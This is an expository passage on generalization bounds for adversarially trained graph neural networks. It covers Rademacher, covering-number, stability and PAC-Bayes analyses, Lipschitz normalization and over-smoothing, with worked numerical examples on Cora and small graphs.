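Adversarial training uses features that an attacker has altered to make the loss as large as possible. For a node i, the adversarial loss is

max ℓ(f(X′)_i, y_i) over all X′ in which each node's features differ from the originals by at most ε.

The adversarial generalization gap is the average of this loss on the test nodes minus its average on the training nodes. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary gap without the absolute value. A small adversarial gap does not imply robustness. For example, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% on clean data to 20% under attack has an adversarial accuracy gap of zero if both figures are the same for training and test nodes.

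Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, bound this gap with transductive Rademacher complexity. For an L-layer GCN with graph matrix g(A), the complexity is at most a factor for the numbers of labelled and unlabelled nodes, multiplied by

(√(2L · log 2) + 1) · ‖g(A)‖∞^L · ω^L · (feature term + ε·s).

Here ω bounds the norms of the weight matrices, and the feature term grows with the size of the features. The factor s depends on how the attack and the weights are measured. If the attacker can change each of d features by up to ε, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector v changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in v. If training limits that sum, then s = 1. If training limits only the Euclidean length of v, the sum can be up to √d times that length, or about 38 times for Cora's 1,433 features,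 so Wen and colleagues recommend penalizing the absolute values of the weights to defend against such attacks.

Their bound also replaces a power of 2 in Esser and colleagues' bound with a square root, which for six layers reduces that factor from 64 to about 3.9. They describe this as improving the dependence on depth from exponential to a square root, but that is true only of this factor. The powers of ‖g(A)‖∞ and ω remain, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth if their product exceeds 1.

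They trained two-layer GCNs on six datasets with a penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights, using coefficients of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. They varied the attack size from 0 to 0.016 per feature and repeated each experiment ten times. The accuracy gap between attacked training and test nodes was smaller with the penalty. This is better evidence than a comparison of architectures because the network and the data stay the same. They attacked the test nodes only after training, since a network that sees the clean test features during training could otherwise appear robust by memorizing them.

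The gap between training and test accuracy can narrow because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. A penalty strong enough to set all first-layer weights to zero would eliminate the gap. We also can't attribute a narrower gap to the Lipschitz constant alone, since the penalty pushes many weights close to zero, which limits the features the network uses.

In other experiments, the gap also changed in the direction the bound predicts. Six-layer networks had larger gaps with A + I than with normalized matrices. The gap shrank when the features were projected to a half or a quarter of their original dimension, and when GCNII mixed a larger share of the initial features into each layer. With more layers, however, the gap first grew and then levelled off or even fell, which Wen and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing.

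Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, use covering numbers instead. They cover the set of possible perturbations, then use this cover to estimate the covering number of the class of networks on the entire perturbed feature matrix. They need the whole matrix because message passing carries a change at one node to others. The cover can be enormous. On Cora, if the attacker can change every entry by up to ε, halving the radius of the covering balls multiplies their number by 2 to the power of 3.9 million. The resulting generalization bound applies to several popular architectures and depends on architecture-related factors. Cao, Li and colleagues also report that adversarial training widened the generalization gap.

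One reason appears in a stability analysis by Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. For K layers, T steps of SGD and n training nodes, their bound on the expected gap is of order

(ηKC)^T · (α_x·ε + KC/n).

Here η is the largest learning rate, α_x limits how fast the gradient changes with the features, and C contains powers of the filter norm and the weight norm. The term with ε does not shrink with more data. An example of its origin is an isolated node with feature 1, a single weight w and a loss that falls at rate 1 as the score rises. The worst perturbation lowers the score from w to w − ε|w|, whose slope jumps by 2ε as w passes zero. The maximum over perturbations therefore puts a corner in the loss even when the original loss is smooth. Two training runs can then move apart at the corner, as in Lei and Ying's analysis of losses with Hölder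 exponent 0.

The powers in C are large, and for five layers the filter norm has exponent 19. With the value 1.465 from the star with four leaves, this factor is about 1,400, and the bound raises it to the power T. The bound is therefore vacuous for ordinary training, though it explains how an attack can add instability that more data does not remove. For attacks on edges with a normalized filter, the perturbation term also contains 1/(d_min + 1), so a low minimum degree loosens the bound. Thinning the graph can increase this factor by lowering the minimum degree.

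PAC-Bayes bounds account for the attack more simply. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) replaces the bound B on feature length with B + ε, where ε is the attack's Euclidean length, and the main term of the generalization bound grows in the same proportion. An attack of 0.016 on each of Cora's features has length 0.61, so for B = 1 the main term increases by 61%.

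*Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* uses Lipschitz continuity to derive both robustness certificates and generalization bounds for networks with uncertain node features. The certificates limit how much an attack can change individual predictions, while the bounds use a covering number for distributions of features. The two guarantees are different, because a prediction can be stable under every small attack and still be wrong.

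### Limits on what the network can fit

A low Lipschitz constant limits how far a network can reduce its training loss. For example, suppose a GCN has no bias terms, all nodes in the graph have the same degree, and the feature vectors have length at most 1. If the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is at most 1, each node's vector of class scores also has length at most 1. With seven classes, the best such vector gives the correct class a probability of 0.33. The cross-entropy therefore cannot fall below 1.11, even if every prediction is correct. Raising the bound on the product from 1 to 10 lowers this minimum to about 0.0001.

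This restriction affects accuracy only when the predicted class must also change over a short distance. Multiplying all scores by ten would remove the limit on the loss without changing any predictions. Training may still suffer because cross-entropy favors larger scores than the cap allows, which can change which nodes the network fits best.

In deep networks, small weight norms also cause a loss of information. Rong and colleagues use a result of Oono and Suzuki. Let s be the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix and λ the largest absolute eigenvalue of Ã below 1. After l layers, the part of the node vectors that distinguishes nodes beyond their degree and connected component has shrunk at least to a fraction

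(s·λ)^l

of its original length, if s·λ is below 1. On the star with four leaves, λ = 1/2. With s = 1, ten layers leave at most about 0.001 of these differences. With s = 1/2, they leave at most 0.000001. Weight decay that lowers s can therefore make a deep GCN harder to train, even as it improves the generalization bound.

LipschitzNorm also limits how unevenly a node can distribute its attention. Its normalized scores lie between −1 and 1, so one neighbour's attention weight can be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times another's. A node that attends to 100 vectors can therefore give any one of them at most 7% of its attention. Dasoulas and colleagues chose this range as a compromise, because smaller scores make attention more uniform and larger ones can destabilize training.

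Lowering the constant does not always reduce training accuracy. Dasoulas and colleagues tested whether networks could carry information from the leaves of a tree to its root. At depth 10, GAT reached 68.3% training accuracy with LipschitzNorm and 47.8% with PairNorm, a normalization designed against over-smoothing. All other variants stayed below 25%. On Cora, a 30-layer GAT without normalization did not improve its training accuracy. In both cases unstable training had prevented a good fit, so LipschitzNorm made more functions reachable in practice even though it restricted the functions the network could represent.
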